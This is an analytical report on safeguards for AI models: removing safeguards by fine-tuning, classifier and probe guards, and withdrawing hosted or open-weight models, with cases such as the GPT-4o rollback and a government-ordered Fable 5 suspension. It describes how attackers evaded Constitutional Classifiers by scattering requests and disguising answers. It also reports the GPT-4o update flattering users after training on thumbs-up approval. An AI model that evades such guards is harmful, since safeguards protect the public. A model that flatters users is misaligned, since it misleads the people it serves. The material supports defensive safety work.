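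### What attackers gain from larger models

Durable safeguards matter more as models grow. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* estimates how dangerous a model is in practice by multiplying its accuracy on WMDP by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is how much this product rises when someone removes the safeguards.

In Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, accuracy on biology rose with size from about 55% to about 85%. Removing safeguards hardly changed accuracy but raised compliance from under 5% in most of the models to as much as 95%. At 95% compliance, usable danger (accuracy times compliance) would be 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81 for the largest. With safeguards in place, it stayed below 0.05 at every size but one. A developer that tested only the intact models would see little sign that the larger ones were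 more dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider what the model could do after malicious fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning away the safeguards typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. The danger figures are rough because they are based on the assumption that a model is as accurate on truly dangerous questions as on WMDP's harmless ones. The pattern comes from only two model families, Llama and Qwen.

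### Raising the attacker's costs

A safeguard can be worth having even if a skilled attacker can defeat it. Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and buyers can decide whether that is enough. A developer could likewise state which kinds of tampering its safeguard resists and for how long. The comparison is limited because 15 minutes may be long enough for a guard to reach a safe, but someone who has downloaded a model's weights can work on them in private for as long as they like.

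Some evidence suggests that defences help against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues tested an attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. A defence called Booster, which they had tuned against this attack, reduced a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but a Llama model's score fell only to 0.41. Against full-strength fine-tuning, none of the tuned defences kept the score below 0.82. The weaker attack resembles what happens when a company's fine-tuning data contains a few harmful examples by mistake. A developer could reasonably add such a defence to protect honest users, if it didn't make the model much worse at their work.

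The case is weaker for deliberate misuse. Suppose that one attack costs $20 to run and a defence fails one time in five. The attacker will need five attempts on average, at a total cost of $100. That might discourage someone who is merely curious, but it won't stop an organised group, which could then publish the model without its safeguards for everyone else to use. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that if an attack cost a significant fraction of the original training, the attacker could train a new model instead. A defence that raised the cost of an attack even to the middle of the range between $100 and the cost of pretraining would be valuable, but nothing in these tests suggests that any defence has done so.

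Attackers can also keep using the old version of a model after a corrected one is released, and they have little reason to switch unless the new version can do something the old one can't. A durable safeguard is therefore most useful in a new, more capable model, if the developer adds it before the first release.

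## What can guards around a model do?

Tamper resistance matters only where attackers can access the weights. Users of a hosted model can't, so its developer can leave the weights unchanged and add classifier guards, which are separate models that read requests or answers and block harmful ones. Anthropic relies on such guards to offer its Claude Fable models to the general public despite their advanced abilities in biology and hacking.

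### One request, several checks

Suppose someone asks Claude Fable 5.2 how a certain virus infects cells. Classifiers check the request before the model answers. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers also check everything else the model reads, such as files, web search results and its memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. If the request passes, the classifiers can still cut the answer off partway through.

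A blocked biology question goes to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, and a blocked hacking question goes to the older Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own apps this happens automatically, and the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Both Opus models have guards too, so the question may still go unanswered. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including biology ones, to discourage coordinated attacks on the guards.

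The last check happens after the model has answered. Some misuse shows up only across many requests, such as when a person spreads a dangerous project over fifty questions that each look innocent. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company therefore keeps requests and answers for at least 30 days, and automated systems review them. This gives customers somewhat less privacy. Businesses that normally have Anthropic store nothing generally can't do so with Fable, although some can get a temporary exemption.

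Telling users about a block also gives attackers feedback. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, one of its safeguards was hidden from users, and Anthropic announced within days that it would make the safeguard visible. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, the company said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, but it still called the hidden version the wrong tradeoff.

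### Why guards are quick to update

After patching a model or making it unlearn something, developers have to check that the new weights still do everything the old ones did. A new guard doesn't change the weights, and as soon as the developer installs it, it covers all the traffic that passes through it, including any from customers' fine-tuned versions. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company took less than three weeks to train the classifier that helped end Fable 5's suspension in June 2026.

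Updates take longer to reach everyone when several companies serve a model. Anthropic installed a new biology classifier on its own services in August 2026, with the versions on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow.

Guards also let a developer apply different restrictions to different users without maintaining a separate unlearned model. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and only approved partners can use it.

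Most of the work in updating a guard is deciding what it should block. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes example requests and answers for each topic, and software translates and rephrases them and adds known jailbreak techniques. Finally, the researchers fine-tune a language model to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones. To cover a new danger, they edit the list and repeat the process.

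The classifier that checks answers has to work before the answer is complete. After each word or part of a word, it estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. A single estimate above a set threshold stops the answer, because the company can't take back text the user has already seen.

### Where to set the threshold

A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Harmful requests are rare, so even a small error rate on harmless ones can produce many false alarms.

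Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. With invented rates, the same classifier might perform like this at two thresholds:

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Number of harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 20 | about 1,000 |
| Low | 95% | 1% | 5 | about 10,000 |

Lowering the threshold stops 15 more harmful requests and blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones, or 600 for each extra harmful request caught. Even at the high threshold, about 93% of blocked requests are harmless, and this rises to 99% at the low one. A company that closed accounts after a single block would therefore mostly punish innocent people.

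Whether 600 false alarms are too many depends on the harm the guard prevents. They would be too many for blocking one rude joke, but perhaps not for blocking a step towards a biological weapon. False alarms also do less damage if a blocked user gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal.

On the most dangerous subjects, Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it considers probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin. Anthropic made the hacking margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing this would frustrate users.

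The margin catches borderline requests that turn out to be harmful and gives some protection against jailbreaks. For example, if the classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, a clearly dangerous request might score 90, and a jailbreak might lower that by 30 points, to 60. A threshold of 70 would let the disguised request through, but a threshold of 40 would still block it. At the lower threshold, the same jailbreak would help only with requests that originally scored below 70, which are less dangerous. A jailbreak that lowered the score by 60 points would defeat both thresholds.

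Other developers have set the balance differently. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind weighted false alarms most heavily when they chose thresholds for a guard against hacking requests. Sharma and colleagues put fixed limits on false alarms, such as an increase of at most half a percentage point on one set of everyday conversations, and then caught as many jailbreaks as possible within those limits. A guard's detection rate is therefore hard to judge without its false-alarm rate.

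### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

The best-known results from 2025 come from two versions of Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that works on the great majority of questions in a dangerous subject. About 183 of them took part actively, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got all ten target questions answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could have used it.

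Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks. It blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds it hadn't been trained on, while the model without classifiers blocked 14%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and running the model took 23.7% more computing. The false alarms were more noticeable on chemistry questions, so the average understates how much they affect chemists.

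Attackers later found two general ways to evade the classifiers. They could scatter a harmful request among harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent without the question. These attacks worked because the original design used one classifier for requests and another for answers, and neither evaluated the two together. Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), two of these attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science exam from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other.

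Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request, which was harder to fool but took 50% more computing. They then added a first classifier that used less computing and passed only suspicious conversations to the second. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a tiny classifier that reads the main model's internal activity. The model produces this activity anyway, so checking it takes almost no extra computing. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combined their scores to decide whether to block.

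The table compares the four designs. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing needed for the guard | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
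| One classifier reading both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final guard uses about 1% of the computing needed to run a large Claude model, which makes it practical to check every conversation.

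The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%, is less impressive than it appears because it compares the new system with the one from the 2025 paper. In the newer side-by-side comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the fall is about a third. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

The evidence on jailbreaks is encouraging but limited. Attackers found only one serious weakness in the final design in 198,000 attempts. They would have found about four at the oldest design's rate and about two at the third design's, so the low count could be partly luck. No one found a universal jailbreak for the final design in more than 1,700 hours of attacks. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

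### Probes at other companies

Google has also used probes to screen requests to its Gemini models for help with hacking. In the design that Kramár and colleagues tested, a very high or very low probe score settles the decision, and a larger language model handles the cases in between. This combination missed fewer attacks than the larger model alone, and used the larger model on less than 10% of requests. But the probes had trouble with prompts much longer than those in their training until the researchers changed the probes' design. Even then, the changes did little to stop attackers who adapted to the guard.

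Many people now use models as agents that work for hours with files and other software, and a guard that reacts to one suspicious sentence could ruin a long session. The company Reflection AI built a probe for such sessions and trained it on passages that an automated system had labelled individually, so it can distinguish a harmful request from the refusal that follows. Alfano, Stein and colleagues report in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) that the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while a general language model that read the text detected 72.7%. The probe flagged 5.4% of the harmless sessions in the same test.

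The probe's error rates depended on the type of traffic. At the same threshold, it flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions but 5.7% of single harmless questions about cybersecurity. Its detection rate fell to 78.7% on single harmful questions. Security professionals would therefore see far more false alarms than most programmers.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that had got past the model's own safeguards. The probe cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded unflagged from 8.27% to 0.56%, but it missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour. The attacker had worked against the model without the probe, so someone who could practise on the guarded system might do better.

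Probes are less convenient than some other guards because each one depends on the internal activity of a particular model. A developer that changes the model may have to retrain the probe, and a customer's fine-tuned version might need its own, much as Aliev and colleagues fitted a separate side network to each descendant model. A classifier that reads only text avoids this problem but takes more compute to run.

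### Fable 5's biology safeguards

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The company preferred to let people use the model for other subjects in the meantime.

Over the summer, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked outside experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the August 2026 update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Users could get help from Fable with things like lab results and symptoms. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

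This is a large improvement for ordinary users, but its effect on detection is unclear. In the invented example above, simply raising the threshold cuts false alarms by 90% but quadruples the number of harmful requests missed. Better rules can reduce false alarms without those extra misses by teaching the classifier that a question about a blood test is harmless. Anthropic reports checking that the new classifier still generally responds to harmful and dual-use research questions, but gives no detection rate for either version and no figure for computing use.

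### Guards for open-weight models

A developer of open-weight models can publish a guard for others to run, as Meta does with Llama Guard. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight guards that OpenAI released in October 2025. They take a policy written by the operator and label text according to it.

Changing an ordinary classifier's policy usually requires retraining it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator only has to edit the written policy. If a company's customer-service bot started giving dangerous advice about medication, the company could write a new rule the same day, without collecting training examples or changing the bot's weights.

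This flexibility makes the guard slower, because it works through the policy in writing before it labels anything. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it where developers lack enough examples to train a good classifier and care more about accurate labels than speed. According to TechInformed, classifiers trained on large sets of labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks. The smaller version needs a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. A small company could afford one, but someone running a chatbot at home may need twice as much hardware.

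Hosting companies could extend a guard's reach a good deal. A company that serves hundreds of open models can put the same text classifier in front of them all, including descendants whose makers accidentally weakened their refusals, without those makers having to install anything. Reflection AI has added its probe to vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running models on servers. In a test of the SGLang version with 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the model's output by 4.8% when it shared the existing hardware and by 0.6% with an extra graphics processor.

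But people who run the weights themselves can leave the guard out, and someone who doesn't want to run a large model at home can look for a host without a filter.

Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with and without a filter. Moonshot's own service had a filter, while another company served the official weights without one. The model behaved worse in several tests on the unfiltered service. However, Agarwal had also left the model's step-by-step reasoning on for one service and off for the other, so it's unclear from the audit how much of the difference came from the filter. A fair comparison would keep the host and all the settings the same and change only the filter.

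## What does withdrawing a model achieve?

If a guard fails and nobody has a better one ready, the developer can stop offering the model. Withdrawing a hosted model takes every copy on the servers out of use, which stops all its harmful answers and leaves users nothing to tamper with. Users also lose its useful answers, so developers have reason to try something milder first.

### Five ways to restrict a hosted model

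*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five kinds of action a developer can take when a model turns out to be dangerous after release.

| Correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block particular people or groups, or admit only approved ones |
| Limit frequency | Cap the prompts per hour, or the number of users or apps |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter answers, shorten the text the model can take in at once, switch off fine-tuning |
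| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off web browsing and other tools |
| Shut down | Take the model off the market, cut power to its servers, or destroy it |

Developers can combine these restrictions to suit the danger. A cap on prompts would slow down someone mass-producing disinformation, but it would do little to stop someone who needs a single recipe for a toxin. A filter would suit that case better. A list of approved users lets a developer keep the model running for an emergency service while everyone else loses access. But in one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a company cuts off even its approved customers because attackers might break into their accounts.

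Shutdown is the most disruptive option. It can break other companies' products and drive those companies to a competitor, and O'Brien and colleagues think it could lead to deaths in some industries. The disruption grows as more people depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on them. A company may be much less willing to withdraw a model that hospitals have used for a year.

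O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to prepare in advance. Contracts should allow for sudden restrictions, and guarantees of uninterrupted service should include exceptions for emergencies, so that a developer doesn't feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model. Customers with safety-critical systems should have a fallback and hear about a shutdown first.

Even a quick shutdown can't recall what a model has already produced. If a user has obtained a pathogen design and shared it, closing the account can't undo that, although it may keep the user from obtaining another.

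The scheme depends on the developer controlling access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues say it does not apply to open-weight models, for which they consider the restrictions "largely unenforceable". They also warn developers to be careful about partners that hold copies of the weights.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, which OpenAI recognised as a possible danger to mental health.

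By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The episode lasted about five days.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, it had begun to reward answers that resembled those users had marked with a thumbs up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Combined with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that it was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release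 test for flattery and released the model anyway. OpenAI was relying on users' approval both to train the model and to check it, so the check was poorly suited to catching flattery that the training had encouraged.

A rollback is about the least disruptive form of withdrawal. People kept a working chatbot and lost only an update that was a few days old. But a rollback can only restore an earlier version, so it doesn't fix a flaw that version also has.

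### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 completely. Anthropic had released Fable on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards for approved partners. That Thursday evening, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

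Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down. A source at the company told Axios that in a call at 1 p.m. officials gave it 90 minutes to do so, citing a national security threat but giving no details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a Commerce Department order that used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The order applied to people abroad, foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, and Fable was offline by about 10 p.m.

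The government had ordered what *Deployment Corrections* would class as a restriction on users, but Anthropic could not apply it, so it became a shutdown. Checking everyone's identity in advance might have let American users keep access, but it would have meant collecting identity documents from a very large number of people who had done nothing wrong.

### How serious was the flaw?

Anthropic considered the flaw minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Amazon's researchers had used the technique to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to get code that showed how to exploit one. When Anthropic later tested less capable models on the same material, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same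 vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, reached a similar view. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people defending software normally ask. If that is right, the shutdown took away very little that an attacker couldn't get from a model still on the market. Withdrawing a model protects against misuse only to the extent that it can do things the remaining models can't.

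The government's case is harder to assess because so little of it is public. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no basis in the order for the restrictions. In Axios's *Scoop* (2026), an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Officials also said that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. This argument concerns the underlying model more than Amazon's technique. If Fable without its safeguards could do far more damage than its rivals, even a small flaw in those safeguards might be a reason for alarm before anyone had used it to obtain anything serious.

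Some officials said the technique had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's tests contradict this. The officials also accused the company of dismissing their concerns. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source close to the company told FOX Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

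Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relays a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the technique. Semafor could not establish what evidence the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access with it.

The fullest official explanation came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true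 if the government was worried about what Mythos could do once somebody got past the safeguards, but outsiders can't tell without a published evaluation.

The order's legal basis is also in doubt. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export rules restrict the release of technology to foreigners, but that someone who prompts Fable receives only an answer, not the weights or the code. Commerce might reply that a foreign company could use many such answers to train a rival model. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenges the order.

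### Resellers and customers

The withdrawal quickly reached other companies' services. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to the model for all users in all regions, according to Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. GitHub (2026) had added Fable to its Copilot coding assistant on June 9 and suspended it in every Copilot product on June 12. Older Claude models stayed available on both services.

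Customers whose software sent requests to Fable had to redirect them. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that a company may use Fable through a sales tool or a coding program without knowing it, especially if that software switches to the newest model automatically. Moving to Opus 4.8 restores the service, but a company in a regulated industry may first have to check that the replacement meets its own rules and its promises to clients.

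This disruption was probably modest, since Fable had been on sale for only three days. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had already been using it, but few could have built much on it by then. Suddenly withdrawing a model that had been in use for a year would have been far more disruptive.

The political reaction may last longer than the outage. Nolan reports that European politicians treated the shutdown as a reason for countries to control their own AI. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Customers who take this risk seriously have a reason to prefer downloaded weights, which nobody can switch off from abroad. So a government that withdraws hosted models too readily may push people towards models it can't withdraw.

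### The fix and the return

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that there were over 100 of them, including federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Fable remained unavailable. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government knew who would be using it.

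Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic expects the answers to be too vague to help an attacker. But the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1. Access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft followed soon afterwards. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained within days that the model had become worse.

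The 99% figure covers a single technique, so it is a poor guide to how Fable would handle a new one. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks and says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to them.

It is also unclear how much the suspension added to the fix. Anthropic could have trained and installed the same classifier while Fable was running, as it does with other updates to its guards. The shutdown did stop people from using the technique on Fable in the meantime. How much that mattered depends on whether the technique opened up Mythos's full abilities or only gave people what they could already get from Haiku 4.5. The pressure of a shutdown may also have led Anthropic to finish the classifier sooner.

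One problem was that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun drafting a scale that rates a jailbreak on four points: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first point. It might score higher on ease, since it apparently involved little more than asking the model to fix some code.

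A shared scale would make such disputes easier to settle, but somebody would still have to decide which score warrants withdrawal. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures immediately for the most severe class of jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid. It also agreed to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, so that officials can raise objections before the public relies on the models.

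### What happens to customers' fine-tuned versions

Suspensions like Fable's are rare, and most hosted models end through planned retirement. What this means for customers' fine-tuned versions depends on the host.

OpenAI shuts them down together with the base model. It normally promises at least six months' notice for a generally available model and three for a specialised variant, though it announced the retirement of GPT-4o from its API only three months ahead. It reserves the right to move faster for safety reasons. It also says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date, so a shutdown may leave a few copies running.

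Google has followed a similar rule. In an email that a customer posted in the forum thread *Vertex*, the company gave April 9, 2025, as the end date for Gemini 1.0 Pro, "including all fine-tuned versions". The customer had fine-tuned a different Gemini model and couldn't tell from the email whether that version would also be withdrawn.

Microsoft gives customers longer. Its mid-2026 schedule allowed fine-tuned versions of six OpenAI models to run for a year after the base models retired, and existing customers could create new ones for at least the first six months. These dates can change, and Microsoft has also listed an earlier date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o.

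A long overlap is convenient when a model is just old. But if the base model has a dangerous flaw, its fine-tuned versions may well share it, and retiring the base on this schedule would leave them running for months. A host that withdraws a model for safety therefore has to withdraw the fine-tuned versions too, or at least put a guard in front of them.

### When the weights are already public

Developers who withdraw an open-weight model can remove only their own copy, and by then other people have usually downloaded it. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and took the weights down about a day later. The team said it had forgotten to run a required pre-release test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the weights reposted them on Hugging Face, which the licence allowed. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay just as quickly,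 but nobody outside the company had a copy of Tay to repost.

In August 2024, the company Runway deleted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, almost two years after its public release, without giving a public reason. Stanford researchers had found in December 2023 that LAION-5B, an image collection used in the model's training, included links to sexual images of children. Other users put the same weights back on Hugging Face under a new name, so the deletion mainly inconvenienced people who had no copy and didn't know where to look. Software that fetched the file automatically from Runway's page also stopped working until someone changed the address.

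Taking down a file can still do some good. A dead link may put off casual misusers. Removal also ends the developer's endorsement, which may lead companies to avoid the model. These effects are probably greatest for an obscure model with few copies. People can find another copy of a model as popular as Stable Diffusion 1.5 in seconds.

Google's withdrawal of Gemma was narrower. In late October 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a US senator, complained to Google that Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Google responded within days by removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. It said that Gemma was meant for developers and that other people had been using it there to ask factual questions. Developers could still reach the model through Google's API, and anyone could still download the weights.

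The withdrawal did not correct Gemma or stop people who wanted it to generate false accusations, but it probably prevented some accidents like the one Blackburn complained of.

Hosting companies can also drop open-weight models from their services. Microsoft scheduled DeepSeek R1 for removal from its cloud service on August 13, 2026. Customers who used the model there would need another host or their own hardware, but its availability elsewhere would not change.

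Government orders have the same limit. Lutnick's order worked because one company could turn Fable off everywhere. The publisher of an open-weight model could be ordered to remove the official file, but the government would still have to pursue every mirror site and private copy, many of them abroad. Export law might not help much either, because its rules exempt software that is already widely disseminated, according to Harvard Law Review.

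### Hosting a model before publishing it

A developer that plans to release a model's weights can host the model first. Millions of people can then use it while the only copies of the weights stay on servers that the developer or its partners control, and the developer can still withdraw the model until it releases the weights. This is a form of staged release, a term OpenAI popularised in 2019 when it published its language model GPT-2 in steps over nine months, starting with the smallest version. However, OpenAI could not withdraw any of those versions once it had published them.

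Suppose a new model has eight serious flaws that its developer missed, and users and testers discover half of the remaining ones every two months. If the developer publishes the weights on the first day, the copies that people download have all eight flaws, and later fixes reach only those who install them. If the developer instead hosts the model for six months and repairs each flaw as it is discovered, the number falls to four, then two, then one. The developer can then publish a model with one undiscovered flaw, and no copies of the earlier versions are in circulation. If one of the eight flaws can't be repaired, the developer can shut the model down and never publish it.

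The hosted period is less informative than this suggests, because users can report only what they encounter. If the developer's filters block harmful answers, nobody outside learns how the model behaves without them, yet people who download the model can omit the filters. Ordinary users also can't test whether a few steps of fine-tuning would remove the model's refusals. The developer would have to run those tests itself, or give outside testers supervised access to the weights, before deciding to publish them.

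Waiting to publish a model's weights also has drawbacks. Researchers can't inspect them in the meantime, and companies that need to run the model on their own computers have to wait or choose another. A rival may also publish an equally capable model, and then the delay protects nobody from deliberate misuse. Elon Musk's company xAI hosted Grok 2 for about a year before it published the weights in August 2025, and stronger open models were available by then. Publication was less risky as a result, because anyone planning misuse had little reason to choose Grok 2, but the weights were also less useful to everyone else.

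## What does the law require of models already on the market?

US officials used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. The European Union's AI Act deals with such cases directly. It sets duties for developers whose models are on the EU market, wherever the developers are based. Since August 2, 2026, it has let the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand that they repair or withdraw a model.

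The Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models". As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) classify a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation such as one multiplication. Training a model with a billion weights on a lot of data takes roughly 10²³ of them.

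The company that puts such a model on the market, its provider, must document it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale threats to public health or security, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding safeguards doesn't take a model out of the class, because the Commission considers that the risk remains and needs continued attention. The Commission's position seems right, given how easily people can remove safeguards from open weights.

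### The deadline for older models

These duties began on August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until August 2, 2027 to comply. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which changed several other dates but did not change this deadline, as the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows.

The amendment set a shorter deadline for one kind of retrofit. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video had until December 2, 2026 to make their existing systems mark output as AI-generated in a form that software can detect.

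DeepSeek R1, which came out in January 2025, gets the extra time, but gpt-oss-120b does not because OpenAI released it on August 5, 2025, three days after the cutoff.

A repaired version of an older model keeps the later deadline of August 2027, because the European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main pretraining run starts as part of the same model. This is sensible for repairs, since developers might otherwise lose the extra time by issuing them. But it may also let a company build new products on an old pretraining run and still wait until the later deadline to comply. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises providers to confirm which of their models the Commission can already act against and to document their reasoning.

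The extra time also seems to limit what the European Commission can do. The Commission says in its published answers to common questions that the Act will apply to older general-purpose models from August 2, 2027. On that reading, if testers in January 2027 found a dangerous flaw in Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, the Commission could not yet use the Act to demand a repair. The weights of these older models have also had the most time to spread.

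### Do developers have to retrain?

Complying with the Act could in principle mean rebuilding a model, for example if its developer had trained it on material it had no right to use. But the European Commission says providers of older models need not retrain them or make them unlearn anything if this is "not possible" for things they have already done, if part of the information about the training data is missing, or if "its retrieval would cause the provider disproportionate burden".

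Read literally, "its" in the last exception refers to the information about the training data, so the burden that counts is the work of recovering old records. The guidelines don't excuse a provider merely because retraining would be expensive.

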